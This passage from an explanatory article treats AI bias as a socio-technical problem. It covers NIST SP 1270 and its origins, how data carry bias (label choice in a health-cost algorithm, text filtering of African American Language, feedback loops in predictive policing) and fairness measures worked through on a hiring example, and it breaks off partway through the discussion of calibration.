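# Bias in AI as a socio-technical problem, and the standards for managing it

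## What bias in AI means and why it is called socio-technical

Bias in artificial intelligence (AI) is a systematic skew in an AI system's output or in how people act on that output. In public debate, the word usually means that a system treats some groups worse than others, as when hiring software passes over qualified women or a medical algorithm underestimates how much care Black patients need. But statisticians, lawyers and psychologists each had their own meaning for "bias" before AI, and writing about AI uses all of these meanings, often in the same text.

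The socio-technical approach holds that bias in an AI system comes from the institutions, people and uses around it as well as from its data and mathematics. A socio-technical system is a technology together with the people and organisations that build it, use it or are affected by it, and the rules around it. The best-known official statement of the approach is *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), published as Special Publication 1270 (SP 1270) by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce that works on measurement and technical standards. It calls the usual remedies (representative datasets, fairer algorithms) vital but incomplete. Those remedies leave out the people who decide what to build and what to do with the results.

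### Three meanings of one word

A statistician calls a result biased when it repeatedly errs in the same direction. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos heavy is biased, while one whose readings vary slightly in both directions is only imprecise, and its errors average out. Schwartz and colleagues take their general definition of bias from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), "the degree to which a reference value deviates from the truth". This sense of the word does not concern people or fairness. Emory and Grossman's *A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI 'Bias' for Legal Practice* (2026) gives the example of a factory where badly calibrated sensors skew a model's predictions of when machines will need repair. Those predictions are biased even though nobody suffers discrimination.

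Lawyers use the term differently, to mean discrimination. US law recognises two main forms, both involving a protected characteristic such as race, sex, age or disability. Disparate treatment is treating a person worse because of that characteristic. Disparate impact is disproportionate harm to a protected group from a rule that is neutral on its face, such as a height requirement that excludes far more women than men. Legality depends on reasons and procedure as well as outcomes. Firing a woman because of her sex is illegal, while firing her for stealing is not, although the outcome is the same. In a disparate impact case, a gap between groups does not settle the matter. The employer may argue that the rule is related to the job and necessary for the business, and the person suing may respond that the employer refused to use an equally effective, less discriminatory alternative.

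Disability fits this scheme badly. Claims under the Americans with Disabilities Act often concern "screen out", in which a person is denied a job because a disability lowers their score on an assessment. Suppose a timed typing test screens out an applicant with a hand tremor. That applicant could still have a claim even if disabled applicants as a group passed at the same rate as everyone else and a comparison of group averages showed no difference.

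The remaining sense, human bias, comes from psychology and means systematic error in how individuals or groups judge, decide and interpret. For example, people anchor on the first number they hear and look for evidence that confirms what they already think. These habits come from mental shortcuts that usually serve people well. Schwartz and colleagues warn that knowing about these habits is not enough to control them. They enter AI through the developers who choose the data and the goal, and through the users who read the output.

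The same tool can be biased in one of the three senses and unbiased in another. Suppose an employer uses a tool to screen 1,000 job applicants, 500 men and 500 women, and the tool has no information about anyone's sex. The employer's standard for a suitable employee is based on managers' ratings of past staff, and 250 of the men and 150 of the women would meet it. The tool makes some mistakes, but they cancel out within each group, so it forwards 250 men and 150 women to interview. Measured against the employer's standard, its selection rates show no statistical bias. There is also no disparate treatment, provided nobody designed the tool to hold women back. However, it selects 50% of the men and 30% of the women, so the women's rate is 60% of the men's, well below the four-fifths ratio that US federal guidelines on hiring set as the threshold for a sign of adverse impact. And if managers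 used to rate women lower for the same work, the employer's standard contains a human bias that comparing the tool's selections with that standard would not reveal.

Emory and Grossman hold that all discriminatory bias is also statistical bias, though not the reverse. The hiring tool fits that claim only if "error" means distance from the applicants' real ability, which nobody has recorded, rather than distance from the data, which a developer can check. Much of the disagreement about whether a system "is biased" arises because each side has a different one of these definitions in mind.

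Some bias is harmless, and some is indispensable. Autocorrect software favours "the" over "teh", and would be useless if it gave both spellings equal weight. Any program that learns from examples needs similar built-in assumptions to draw conclusions about new cases, and computer scientists have called these assumptions "bias" since at least 1980. (Engineers also use the word for a number inside a neural network that shifts the point at which a unit responds, which has nothing to do with fairness.) Emory and Grossman compare two identical loaded dice. A gambler secretly uses one to cheat players who expect chance to decide the game. Pupils make the other for a class challenge in which the whole group earns a better grade for every six and the teacher allows any method. Because both dice are equally biased, the wrong must lie in the gambler's purpose and secrecy.

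### Where the socio-technical idea came from

Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum worked out most of this before machine learning was in wide use. They sketched a framework in 1993 and published it in full as "Bias in Computer Systems" in 1996. *Minimizing Bias in Computer Systems* (Friedman, Brok et al., 1996) summarises the framework and describes a workshop that tried it out on real cases. Their definition is narrower than the statistician's: a computer system is biased if it "systematically and unfairly discriminates" against some people in favour of others. This excludes systematic errors with no unfair result and unfair results that happen only once.

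Friedman and Nissenbaum sorted bias by its source. Preexisting bias comes from social institutions, practices and attitudes, and enters a system through its designers or their clients, sometimes despite good intentions. Technical bias arises from design choices and the limits of hardware and software. The workshop report gives the example of punch-card voting machines, whose layout and long written instructions led less educated voters to spoil their ballots. Emergent bias appears only after release, when the users or the surrounding culture differ from what the designers expected. For instance, American educational software that rewards competitive play can disadvantage pupils from a more cooperative culture.

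The workshop drew on a handful of cases that participants brought. One had bought an adventure game for his daughter and found that she could play only as a male thief, a male magician or a male warrior. Such cases illustrate the categories but don't show how common each kind of bias is. The proposals have aged well, though. A quarter of a century before NIST's draft, Friedman and colleagues wanted developers to log biases as they log software bugs. They also wanted freedom from bias to become one of the standards for judging a system, perhaps through the ISO 9000 rules on quality management, which many software companies were then adopting.

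By the late 2010s a research field had grown up around fairness in machine learning, and most of its papers treated fairness as something to compute from a model's inputs and outputs. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, argued that this was a category error. Fairness, on their account, is a property of social and legal systems such as employment and criminal justice, and a model is only one part of such a system. They named five traps into which researchers fall when they forget it:

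- The framing trap is to leave out part of the system that is supposed to be fair, such as the judge or recruiter who acts on a score.
- The portability trap is to move a tool from one social setting to another where its assumptions no longer hold.
- The formalism trap is to mistake a formula for the full meaning of fairness, which also depends on procedure and context and remains open to political dispute.
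- The ripple effect trap is to overlook how a new tool changes the behaviour and values of the organisation that adopts it.
- The solutionism trap is to miss the possibility that the best answer involves no technology.

The framing trap has the clearest mechanism. A developer might guarantee that a tool scoring defendants on their risk of failing to appear in court will keep racial disparity under some percentage at given score thresholds. The guarantee covers only the scores, but a judge decides whether a defendant goes home or to jail, and may follow the tool's recommendation on some days and ignore it on others. If the judge departs from it more often for defendants of one race, the guarantee may be worthless even though the code is not at fault. The same problem can arise when a recruiter decides whom to call from the hiring tool's list of 400 names.

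Selbst and colleagues use the four-fifths ratio to illustrate the formalism trap. Computer scientists turned the ratio into a formula and called it "disparate impact", though in law the ratio is only the first step of a longer argument.

Selbst and colleagues make a conceptual argument with examples, and do not measure how often fairness research goes wrong in practice. They also concede that nobody can design for every social contingency. They ask only that designers draw the boundary of the system around at least one social element as well as the technical ones, and tell people where it lies so that they know what a claim of fairness covers.

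### How NIST came to write SP 1270

A February 2019 executive order directed NIST to plan the federal government's role in AI standards. NIST released the plan that August, recommending a deeper and longer-term commitment to standards work. The plan also listed what people need to trust an AI system, including accuracy, privacy, safety and security, and the control of harmful bias. Of these, bias was the least clearly defined. NIST's *Bias in AI Workshop* (2020), held online on August 18, aimed to bring the field closer to agreeing on a definition. The morning panel discussed biased data. The afternoon panel, titled "Algorithmic bias is in the question, not the answer", discussed bias "beyond data".

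The first draft, *A Proposal for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, followed in June 2021. Schwartz, Down and colleagues (2021) had surveyed 313 articles, books, reports and news items. They thought that tackling bias one use at a time would never scale, so they proposed managing it at set points in the life of any AI system. Their goal was to reduce bias rather than reach "zero risk". NIST (2021) asked the public for comments and extended the deadline from August 5 to September 10.

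Many of the replies were hostile. The American Civil Liberties Union (2021) called the draft "overly tech-determinist" and said it left out, among other things, the social setting in which AI operates, the exclusion of the people it affects, weak existing policy, and market incentives that reward untrustworthy products. It also urged NIST, a measurement agency, to seek to improve troubled institutions before pushing AI into them. The *Comment of 20 Civil Rights and Community-Based Organizations* (2021) accused NIST of an unhelpful and "dangerously idealistic" focus on fixing the algorithm. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2021), a digital rights group, objected to the draft's "context-agnostic approach". Brooklyn Defender Services (2021) joined other public defenders and advocates in opposing publication altogether.

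Other comments published by NIST criticized the draft's definitions. Mike Zajko, a sociologist at the University of British Columbia, objected to the glossary's definition of societal bias as "an adaptable byproduct of human cognition". Sexism, he wrote, is the product of identifiable social hierarchies. Kathy Rondon, who works on data governance, objected to defining bias as deviation from the truth, because if the truth is discriminatory, a system that reproduces it faithfully counts as unbiased. The hiring tool had this problem. Another commenter, from the security company OneSpan, could not find NIST's definition in the ISO standard that the draft cited. Not everyone wanted more about society. Stuart Millar of the security firm Rapid7 asked for technical, algorithmic remedies. The engineer Doug Verret thought it "utter folly" to design for uses outside the specification, and wanted principles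 that would spare developers from examining every case separately.

NIST published the final text on March 15, 2022. It ran to 86 pages, up from 30 in the draft. Reva Schwartz was the only original author who remained, and two of the new authors, Andrew Burt and Patrick Hall, came from BNH.AI, a law firm that specialises in AI. Schwartz said in NIST's announcement that the main difference between the versions was the emphasis on social context. According to FedScoop's 2022 news article *NIST takes socio-technical approach to AI bias en route to management standard*, SP 1270 was the first document in which NIST consistently treated AI systems as socio-technical.

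The draft already contained the call to look at AI within the social system around it, in nearly the same words, but the idea carried more weight after the comments. Schwartz and colleagues added a section on discrimination law, and state that they did so in response to comments. They sorted the biases, which the draft had listed alphabetically, into categories. They kept the disputed ISO definition but moved it under the heading of statistics, and warned that the statistical view does not convey the full range of risks.

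### The categories, the problem areas and the lifecycle

SP 1270 (Schwartz et al.) divides AI bias into three categories. Systemic bias occurs when the ordinary rules and practices of institutions advantage or disadvantage social groups, with or without intent. SP 1270 names institutional racism and sexism as the most common examples, and also includes buildings and services whose designers overlooked disabled people. Statistical and computational bias is systematic error that comes from unrepresentative data or from the way a model processes data. Human bias is the kind psychologists study, and includes mistakes in interpreting a system's output.

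Friedman and Nissenbaum classify bias by when it enters a system, whether before the design, during it, or in use, while NIST classifies it by what produces it. NIST's scheme therefore divides preexisting bias between two categories, with an institution's habits under systemic bias and a designer's personal prejudice under human bias. Discriminatory bias, the lawyer's concern, has no separate category because any of NIST's three can lead to it.

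In the hiring example, a company that has long given its best assignments to men has a systemic bias. If most of its records describe men, the model may judge women less accurately, which is a statistical bias. A recruiter who takes a low score as proof of a weak candidate adds a human bias. Real cases are harder to classify. Schwartz and colleagues give software that guesses gender from faces as an example of systemic bias, but they attribute it partly to training data that underrepresent some groups, which is a statistical bias by their own definition. The categories are more useful for finding biases than for sorting them. No one knows how the categories combine, either. Apostol Vassilev, a co-author, asked about a human placed in the loop to check a machine: "Do their biases attenuate each other or amplify each other?" Vassilev told FedScoop that the question was open.

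The guidance in SP 1270 centres on three problem areas: datasets, testing and human factors. Developers tend to use the data they can get, which may leave people out or accurately record past discrimination. In testing, which NIST calls TEVV (test, evaluation, validation and verification), developers often cannot measure what they care about, such as suitability for a job, and have to measure something related instead. Human factors cover the prejudices and blind spots of people and organisations, including the hope that a human reviewer will catch the machine's errors. Schwartz and colleagues offer techniques for each area but present none of them as a complete solution.

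They also map bias onto the stages of the AI lifecycle, which they adapted from versions by the US General Services Administration and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. In pre-design, people define the problem and decide whether it needs AI and which data to use. Who has the power to make these choices matters as much as the choices themselves. In design and development, engineers analyse the requirements, choose and train a model, look for sources of bias, and check before release that their remedies keep the system within preset limits. In deployment, people start using the system, and the organisation must monitor it and retrain or withdraw it if necessary.

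Test and evaluation, which was not a separate stage in the 2021 draft, runs continuously alongside the other stages. If the hiring tool goes to a new branch and the employer retrains it on local data, the employer and the vendor should measure its bias again together. If the results disappoint, they return to pre-design and reconsider the data and the question. The worst mistake in the hiring example, taking managers' ratings as the standard of a good employee, belongs to that stage, before anyone has written code. This cycle of testing and revision partly meets Verret's complaint that the draft offered no way to catch biases arising between stages.

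### What force such a document has

Despite its title, SP 1270 is voluntary guidance from NIST, not a standard. Organisations may follow all, some or none of it, and it contains few firm requirements that an auditor could check. NIST planned to go further, and Schwartz told FedScoop that the practices it was collecting could "eventually become a standard".

Bodies such as ISO publish several types of document with easily confused names. A technical report may survey a field or explain a problem, but it sets no requirements, so no one can comply with it. A technical specification does set requirements, but the committee behind it thinks the subject is too new, or agreement too limited, for a full standard, and reviews it after a few years. A standard has gone through the whole process of drafting, comment and voting by national members. Its requirements usually contain the word "shall", and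 an outside auditor can check an organisation against them.

Even a full standard is not binding by itself. It gains force when a contract makes compliance a condition of sale, a regulator accepts compliance as evidence of good practice, or a statute attaches legal consequences to it, as European law does with some standards. A law, by contrast, applies to everyone within its scope, whether or not they have heard of it, and courts and agencies can impose penalties for breaking it.

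SP 1270 states that it creates neither a legal requirement nor a legal defence. An employer that followed every recommendation in it would still have to justify the hiring tool under discrimination law if one of the 350 women the tool rejected went to court.

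## How data carry bias into a system

Datasets are the first of the three problem areas in SP 1270. Bias can get into a dataset through the choice of people it describes, what its creators measured, or what later users do with it. Most datasets have more than one of these problems.

### Who gets into the data

Developers usually adapt their question to fit existing data rather than collect new data to answer it, which Schwartz and colleagues describe as the urge to "go where the data is". An online questionnaire or a scrape of social media describes the users of one platform, yet developers train models on such data and apply them to everybody. *Machine learning for medical imaging*, a survey of the field, found the same tendency in medical research, where the available datasets often guided the work more than clinical relevance did.

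Training tends to worsen results for small groups, because most methods minimise the total number of errors. Suppose a company has records of 900 men and 100 women and is choosing between two screening rules. One misjudges 10% of the men and 30% of the women, for a total of 120 errors. The other misjudges 15% of each, for a total of 150. Training selects the first rule. But if 500 men and 500 women then apply, the first rule makes 200 errors and the second makes 150.

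The text used to train language models is also a sample of whatever was available, mostly from the web. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 open collections of mainly English text for African American Language (AAL), a rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans speak. They used an automatic classifier to count the documents most likely to be AAL. The share was highest, at 0.18%, in the least filtered collection. It was 0.007% in another and lower still in one limited to educational pages.

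These counts are rough. When native speakers of AAL checked samples from a collection called C4, they found identifiable AAL features in fewer than half of the texts at every level of classifier confidence. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The classifier may also miss pages that mix AAL with other kinds of English. Even so, correcting errors of that size would not raise AAL from a fraction of one percent to a fair share of the data. The quality of the sample matters too. Some of the supposed AAL was song lyrics, and some came from companies' social media accounts.

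### Accurate records of an unequal past

A dataset can include everyone in the right proportions and still carry bias, because it may record unequal treatment. The *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019) gives the example of hiring tools at Amazon and elsewhere, which developers trained on past data to predict who would do well. If a company has mostly hired and promoted men, a tool trained on its records will learn to favour applicants who resemble those men. The records may be accurate, and adding more of the same kind would only reinforce the pattern.

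It is not always clear how much of a pattern in data comes from past discrimination. Word embeddings represent words as positions in a mathematical space, so that a program can add and subtract them. Calculating "doctor" minus "father" plus "mother" might give "nurse". Schwartz and colleagues suggest that this result may reflect old stereotypes about which sex does which job, or it may reflect the verb "to nurse", which naturally occurs near "mother". The arithmetic alone does not show how much each contributes.

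### Why deleting race or sex does not remove it

A model can still discriminate by race or sex after developers delete those columns from its data, because the other columns usually contain much of the same information. A postcode can indicate race, and browsing history can indicate gender. Developers sometimes overlook this and assume that deleting the columns prevents discrimination.

The hiring tool from the previous section has no information about anyone's sex. Suppose 300 of the 500 women and 100 of the 500 men have a gap of a year or more in their employment. Someone who guessed that every applicant with a gap was a woman and every other applicant was a man would be right about 700 of the 1,000. If the tool marks applicants down for gaps, three quarters of those it marks down will be women, even if it never infers anyone's sex.

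The same thing can happen where nobody recorded race. The makers of C4 used a list of offensive terms to exclude web pages. Deas and colleagues calculated that the list removed about 8% of all documents but 37% of those that a classifier had labelled as African American Language (AAL). They also tested 16 automatic filters for language, toxicity and quality, and most were more likely to keep the English associated with white Americans than to keep AAL.

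Deleting the proxies for a protected attribute, as well as the attribute itself, is seldom practical. *The long road to fairer algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) gives the example of parole decisions. A developer can leave out ethnic origin and keep the number of previous offences, but that number may reflect biased policing. Since most data are biased to some degree, the developer may have to choose between removing nearly everything and keeping biased data.

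### Health costs in place of health

The label is the outcome that a model learns to predict. If nobody has recorded the outcome that matters, developers use other data they have as the label, which can introduce bias even when the sample is large and the model accurate. The best-documented case comes from American health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that selects patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, such tools are applied to roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

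The researchers had unusual access to the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the patients' later outcomes. Their main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 white insured primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients scoring above the 97th percentile for the programme, and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration.

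Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. They also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

The algorithm did not use race as an input. The bias came from the label, because the algorithm predicted what a patient would cost in the coming year and the hospital treated that prediction as a measure of need. It forecast costs well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty made care harder to reach even for insured people, and that distrust and doctors' own prejudices also played a part.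 Patients who don't get treatment cost less, so the algorithm scored them as healthy.

The most quoted estimate of how much difference a better label would make comes from a simulation, in which the share of Black patients among those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This requires knowledge of everyone's actual health, which no forecast can provide.

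A more realistic test was to train new models on the same hospital's data. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three, changing only the label and leaving race out each time. They then looked at the patients above the 97th percentile in data they had held back:

| Label the model learned to predict | Black patients in the top group | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top group |
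|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients. It also made forecasts of cost less accurate, which matters if the aim is to save money but much less if it is to help the sick.

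The manufacturer then repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company kept the sample, inputs and training process the same but tried a label that combined health with cost. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

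The initial study covers one hospital, but the manufacturer replicated the result, so it is unlikely to be specific to that hospital. The mechanism also applies well beyond medicine. In the hiring example, managers' ratings stand in for ability, as costs stood in for health.

### Annotators and missing records

Some labels come from hired annotators, who might mark a comment as toxic or name the gesture in a video. The model is trained on their answers as if they were fact, so their perceptions become part of the data. Deas and colleagues asked three annotators to rate texts from C4. All three were native speakers of AAL with training in linguistics, so they might be expected to agree.

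The researchers measured agreement with kappa, a statistic that equals 1 when annotators agree completely and 0 when they agree no more often than expected by chance. Annotators agreed substantially on whether a native speaker had written a text (kappa = 0.62), less on whether a language model ought to produce such text (0.19), and no better than chance on whether the text was stereotypical or harmful (−0.02).

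A developer could settle each "stereotype" label by majority vote, but a different three raters might well produce different labels. The same problem affects one of the study's main findings, that more than a quarter of the AAL texts in C4 may be inappropriate and reinforce stereotypes, because it depends on these ratings. The researchers attribute the disagreement to differing personal perspectives and conclude that AAL speakers should take part in developing models. Their participation would bring in relevant judgement but wouldn't produce a single correct answer.

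Missing data can also mislead. Values missing at random do little harm, because the remaining data still resemble the whole, but records often go missing for reasons connected with the people they describe. A hospital, for example, has test results only for the patients someone decided to test, and developers commonly treat untested patients as healthy. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 patients in each of two groups have an infection, and doctors test 90 of the sick patients in one group and 70 in the other. Even with a perfect test, the data will show infection rates of 9% and 7%, and a model will learn that the second group is at lower risk.

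Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024), in *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, compared how often Black and white patients were tested in emergency departments in Boston and Ann Arbor. They paired visits by Black and white patients with the same age, sex, complaint and urgency score, which left 94,320 visits in Boston and 141,510 in Ann Arbor. In Boston, 63.0% of the white patients and 61.3% of the Black patients had a complete blood count, and 10.3% of the white patients and 9.5% of the Black patients had a blood culture, which detects serious infections. The gaps in Ann Arbor were similar.

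These differences are small and do not all go in the same direction. Black patients were more likely to have a troponin test, which doctors use to detect heart damage. The researchers could not tell who needed a test, so part of the gap may be unnecessary testing of white patients. They also trained no model, so the harm to predictions remains an inference, though a plausible one because MIMIC-IV, the Boston dataset, is among the most widely used for training clinical models.

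The problem also complicates the remedy in the health costs study. A count of chronic conditions is a better label than cost, but it includes only diagnosed conditions, so it still depends on access to care.

### Second-hand datasets and their documentation

People reuse datasets for purposes their creators never considered. Schwartz and colleagues warn that reused data can lose their connection with the time and society they came from. Job records from one country or decade may poorly represent applicants in another, and the people in those records may not have consented to the new use.

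In an extreme case, nobody knows what the original setting was. Alexander Gibson was searching for medical data for a PhD on Kaggle, a website that hosts datasets and data analysis competitions. He could find no information about where the data had come from, according to Retraction Watch's *'Comically bad' datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes*. *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance* (Gibson, White and colleagues, 2026) then examined two popular Kaggle datasets, one on stroke and one on diabetes, and found 125 studies that had built prediction models from them. There was evidence that three of the models had been used in clinical practice, and a patent for a medical device cited another.

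Neither dataset met any of the nine criteria that the team took from TRIPOD+AI, a reporting checklist for clinical prediction models. In July, the Australian university QUT (2026) reported that journals had retracted seven articles based on the data. The study does not show that any of the models treats one group worse than another, and nobody can check because it is not known who the patients were or whether they existed.

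Documentation is the usual remedy. ThePrint, an Indian news outlet, lists the questions the researchers tried to answer: who collected the data, where, when and under what conditions, how they chose the sample, whether the patients were real, and whether an ethics committee had approved the work. A datasheet is a fuller record that accompanies a dataset. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the format in 2018, borrowing the idea from the electronics industry, where components come with specification sheets. A datasheet covers why the dataset exists, what it contains and leaves out, how people collected, cleaned and labelled it, which uses suit it, and who maintains it.

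A datasheet for the hiring tool's training data would state that managers' ratings were the measure of a good employee. A buyer would then have a reason to ask how managers arrived at those ratings, which the buyer would not have from seeing the numbers alone, though the datasheet would not make the ratings any fairer.

### Feedback loops

Once a system is in use, people act on its output, and their actions produce new data that the next version may learn from. In predictive policing, the standard example, police departments use software to forecast where crime will occur, send officers there, and add what the officers find to the records.

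Suppose two districts, A and B, have the same amount of crime. Because of past police habits, A has 60 recorded arrests and B has 40. In each round the police send out 1,000 patrols, and one patrol in ten makes an arrest, whichever district it visits. The table gives the total recorded arrests under two policies. In the first, the police divide patrols in proportion to past arrests. In the second, they send every patrol to the district with more arrests.

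| | Patrols in proportion: A / B | All patrols to the top district: A / B |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 / 40 | 60 / 40 |
| After round 1 | 120 / 80 | 160 / 40 |
| After round 2 | 180 / 120 | 260 / 40 |
| After round 3 | 240 / 160 | 360 / 40 |

Under the proportional policy, A keeps 60% of the arrests indefinitely. No one can tell from the data that the districts are alike, and as the gap grows from 20 arrests to 80, it looks like increasingly strong evidence that they differ. Under the other policy, A's share rises from 60% to 90% in three rounds.

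Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, analysed the proportional policy mathematically, with chance included. They pictured the records as an urn of red and black balls, one colour for each district. Each day an officer draws a ball, puts it back, patrols the district of that colour, and adds another ball of the same colour if a crime turns up. If *a* and *b* are the numbers of balls for the two districts, and *p* and *q* are the chances of finding a crime on a visit to each, then the probability that the next new ball belongs to A is

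*ap* / (*ap* + *bq*).

When the crime rates are equal, *p* and *q* cancel out and leave *a* / (*a* + *b*), which is A's existing share of the records. That share has no tendency to move towards one half. It varies by chance at first, then settles at a random value whose likely range depends only on the starting records.

Slightly unequal rates have a more drastic effect. If the chance of finding a crime is 10% in A and 11% in B, and both start with equal records, A supplies 10/21 of the new entries, or about 48%, which is its correct share of crime. But this lowers A's share of the records and therefore of the patrols, so A supplies less than 48% of the next entries, and its share keeps falling. Ensign and colleagues proved that in the long run all the patrols go to B.

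Crimes that residents report weaken the feedback loop in predictive policing, because they enter the records regardless of where police patrol, but the loop remains unless someone also corrects the data that officers generate. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) quotes a comparison with earthquakes, which inspired the model behind PredPol, a well-known policing program. The method suits earthquakes because there are "seismographs everywhere", whereas police see crime mainly where they patrol.

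It is harder to establish how far this happens in real cities. Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran the best-known test, which they summarise in HRDAG's *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016). They fed drug crime records from Oakland, California, into PredPol's published algorithm. The American Mathematical Society reports that the simulated police targeted Black people at roughly twice the rate of white people, although estimated drug use was similar in both groups. The test did not use forecasts that any police force had acted on. PredPol's founders replied with a study in Los Angeles. According to The Markup (2021), they found about the same arrest rate for people of colour whether the software or human analysts chose the locations. This suggests that the software was no worse than the analysts, but does not show whether either was fair.

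*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) used crime records from Baltimore to compare PredPol, a predictive policing system, with hot spots policing, an older and simpler method that sends officers where crime has recently been high. Both produced feedback loops. Over 300 simulated days, PredPol was generally fairer and more accurate, but its bias grew faster, so a longer run might reverse the ranking. The direction of the bias depended on the data: PredPol's predictions shifted towards Black neighbourhoods when it used records of aggravated assault, and towards white neighbourhoods in most scenarios when it used records of all crimes.

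Semsar and colleagues assumed that the records included every crime and that residents everywhere were equally likely to report crimes. Their results therefore cannot show how biased the records were at the start. They do undermine the assumptions that a loop always harms the same group and that a city avoids the problem by going back to simpler methods.

Hiring has its own feedback loop. The employer in the running example interviews 400 applicants and never finds out how the other 600 would have performed. If the tool wrongly rejected some of the 350 women among those 600, the employer won't be able to discover the mistake from later records.

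### Whether a dataset suits its purpose

According to SP 1270, the main question about data is whether there are datasets fit for the purpose and setting in which the system will work. Schwartz and colleagues want developers to consider three things. The first is statistical representation, including whether a pattern in the whole dataset disappears or reverses within its groups. The second is the social setting, and they compare accounting for it to the way building codes adapt general principles to local geography. The third is the influence of the people involved, such as whoever decided which records to discard as errors.

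This list gives things to investigate but sets no threshold for passing. It is useful because it lets a developer conclude that the data are unsuitable. For the hiring tool, the statistical check might show too few women in the data, which a developer could try to fix. An examination of the workplace might show that managers gave men the best assignments and then based ratings on the results. In that case, the company may have no suitable data, however many records it holds.

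Balancing the numbers of men and women addresses only the statistical part of the problem. Suppose managers rated 50% of the 900 men and 30% of the 100 women in the company's records as suitable. If the developer adds 800 more women with similar ratings, the data will contain 900 of each sex, but only 270 of the women, still 30%, will count as suitable. The model will predict women's ratings more accurately, including any prejudice in them, and employment gaps will still tend to identify women. Reweighting the records to give women more weight has the same limit if it only evens out group sizes. The health costs study supports this, since the 84% reduction came from changing the label without changing the sample.

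Synthetic data, which a program generates to imitate real records, appeal to developers who cannot find those 800 women. A generator trained on the 100 real records can produce any number of new ones, which may help a model that performs poorly on a small group. But the generator learns only from the original records, so it will reproduce the managers' ratings and cannot supply information about the kinds of women the company never hired.

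Synthetic records can also be mistaken for real ones. Gibson and colleagues could not verify that either dataset was authentic. Gibson told The Medical Republic (*AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets*) that the team had raised the issue of synthetic data with Kaggle, which answered that the datasets were legitimate and broke no rules. A developer who used either dataset to fill a gap in a hospital's records might be adding invented patients, with no way of knowing which groups they were supposed to represent.

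## How unequal treatment is measured

Anyone with records of a system's decisions can measure how those decisions differ between groups. There are several ways to do this, and a tool can appear to treat groups equally by one measure and unequally by another. The law does not settle which measure to use, since American regulators and courts, as Schwartz and colleagues note, have no uniform way of measuring illegal bias.

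### One tool, several measures

Suppose another 1,000 people apply to the employer in the hiring example, 600 from ethnic group A and 400 from ethnic group B. Assume the employer has correctly labelled everyone as qualified or unqualified. The tool selects 300 people from A and 100 from B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified and selected (true positives, TP) | 240 | 80 |
| Unqualified but selected (false positives, FP) | 60 | 20 |
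| Qualified but rejected (false negatives, FN) | 60 | 40 |
| Unqualified and rejected (true negatives, TN) | 240 | 260 |

The base rate, meaning the share of a group that the labels count as qualified, is 0.50 in A and 0.30 in B. The usual measures are all ratios of the counts above:

| Measure | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) / everyone in the group | 0.50 | 0.25 |
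| Impact ratio | group's selection rate / highest group's selection rate | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| True positive rate (TPR) | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| False positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The impact ratio shows how evenly the groups share the benefit. Requiring similar selection rates protects a group from exclusion, whatever the cause, and does not depend on the labels. Researchers call equal selection rates demographic parity or statistical parity. Hardt, Price and Srebro object in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) that this standard can rule out a perfect tool. In the example, a tool that made no mistakes would select 300 people from A and 120 from B, for an impact ratio of only 0.60.

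The true positive rate shows how likely a qualified person is to get through, so it protects qualified applicants. The tool misses one in five of them in group A and one in three in group B. Hardt and colleagues call equal true positive rates "equal opportunity". Their stricter standard, equalised odds, also requires equal false positive rates:

P(selected | label *y*, group A) = P(selected | label *y*, group B), for *y* = qualified and *y* = unqualified.

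A tool that always predicts correctly meets this standard. Hardt and colleagues add that the standard shifts the burden of poor predictions from the disadvantaged group to the decision-maker, who then has a reason to collect better data.

In hiring, a false positive benefits the applicant and harms the employer. Where a positive result means jail, keeping the false positive rate low protects people who would have done nothing wrong.

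Precision matters most to the people who rely on the output. A recruiter using the tool's list will find that four in five candidates from each group are qualified, and so has no reason to discount the candidates from group B. Equal precision is also called predictive parity.

Many tools produce a score instead of a yes or no, and for these the matching idea is calibration. A score is calibrated across groups if the same score means the same chance of the outcome in each:

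P(qualified | score *s*, group A) = P(qualified | score *s*, group B), for every *s*.

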